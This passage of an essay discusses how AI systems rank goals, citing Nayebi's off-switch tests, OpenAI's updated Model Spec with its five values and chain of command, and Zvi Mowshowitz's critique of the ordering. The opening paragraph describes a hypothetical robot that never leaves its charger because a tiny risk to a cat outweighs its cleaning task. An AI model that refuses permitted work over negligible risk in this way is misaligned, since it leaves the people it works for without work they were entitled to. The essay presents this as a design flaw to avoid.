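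A strict order can keep a system from ever pursuing its lower goals. If the robot's first goal is to minimize the probability of hurting the cat, and cleaning is second, it will never leave its charger, because even a one-in-a-billion risk to the cat outweighs a clean flat. Nayebi largely avoids this by making the higher goals tests of the next action, such as whether the off-switch will still work. Many actions can pass these tests, and the system can then choose the one that is best for its task.

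OpenAI uses a looser order in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values: following people's intentions faithfully, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and taking care over those affected. OpenAI calls the first of these "the foundation", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

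Faithfulness to intent still has limits. The Model Spec's *chain of command* ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which developers and users can't change, from defaults, which they can. A request for help making a bomb conflicts with a hard rule, so the model should refuse. A user can override the default against abuse by asking for a humorous insult. This arrangement is similar to setting a minimum level for safety and then doing as well as possible on other goals.

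Written rules also save computation. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might work out the right behaviour by itself with enough research and thinking, but says specific guidance makes the model more efficient and predictable. Without such guidance, the model would have to repeat the same reasoning for many similar requests and might reach different conclusions.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the order of the five values leaves the hardest choices open. He notes that the values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Putting one value first doesn't determine how much of another to give up for it. For example, under the Model Spec, models should avoid irreversible side effects and also finish tasks quickly, but it doesn't specify how much speed to give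 up to reduce the risk of those effects.

The first value can also be ambiguous by itself. Suppose a user asks for help sending an angry email that they will probably regret. The model could be faithful to what they want now and send it, or to what they would want after a night's sleep and wait. Under the updated Model Spec, the model should mention the likely regret where appropriate, but not treat its prediction as the user's decision. This is sensible for an email, but it is less clear how it applies when the user can't reply and the model must act immediately.

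OpenAI accepts that no written document can anticipate every case, and that "intelligence alone" doesn't determine which ethical trade-offs to make. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs rulings and clarifications as new cases arise. It also says that its models don't yet fully follow the document, partly because training can't cover every situation. More rulings can settle more cases, but they also give people more rules to agree on, which adds to the burden Nayebi describes.
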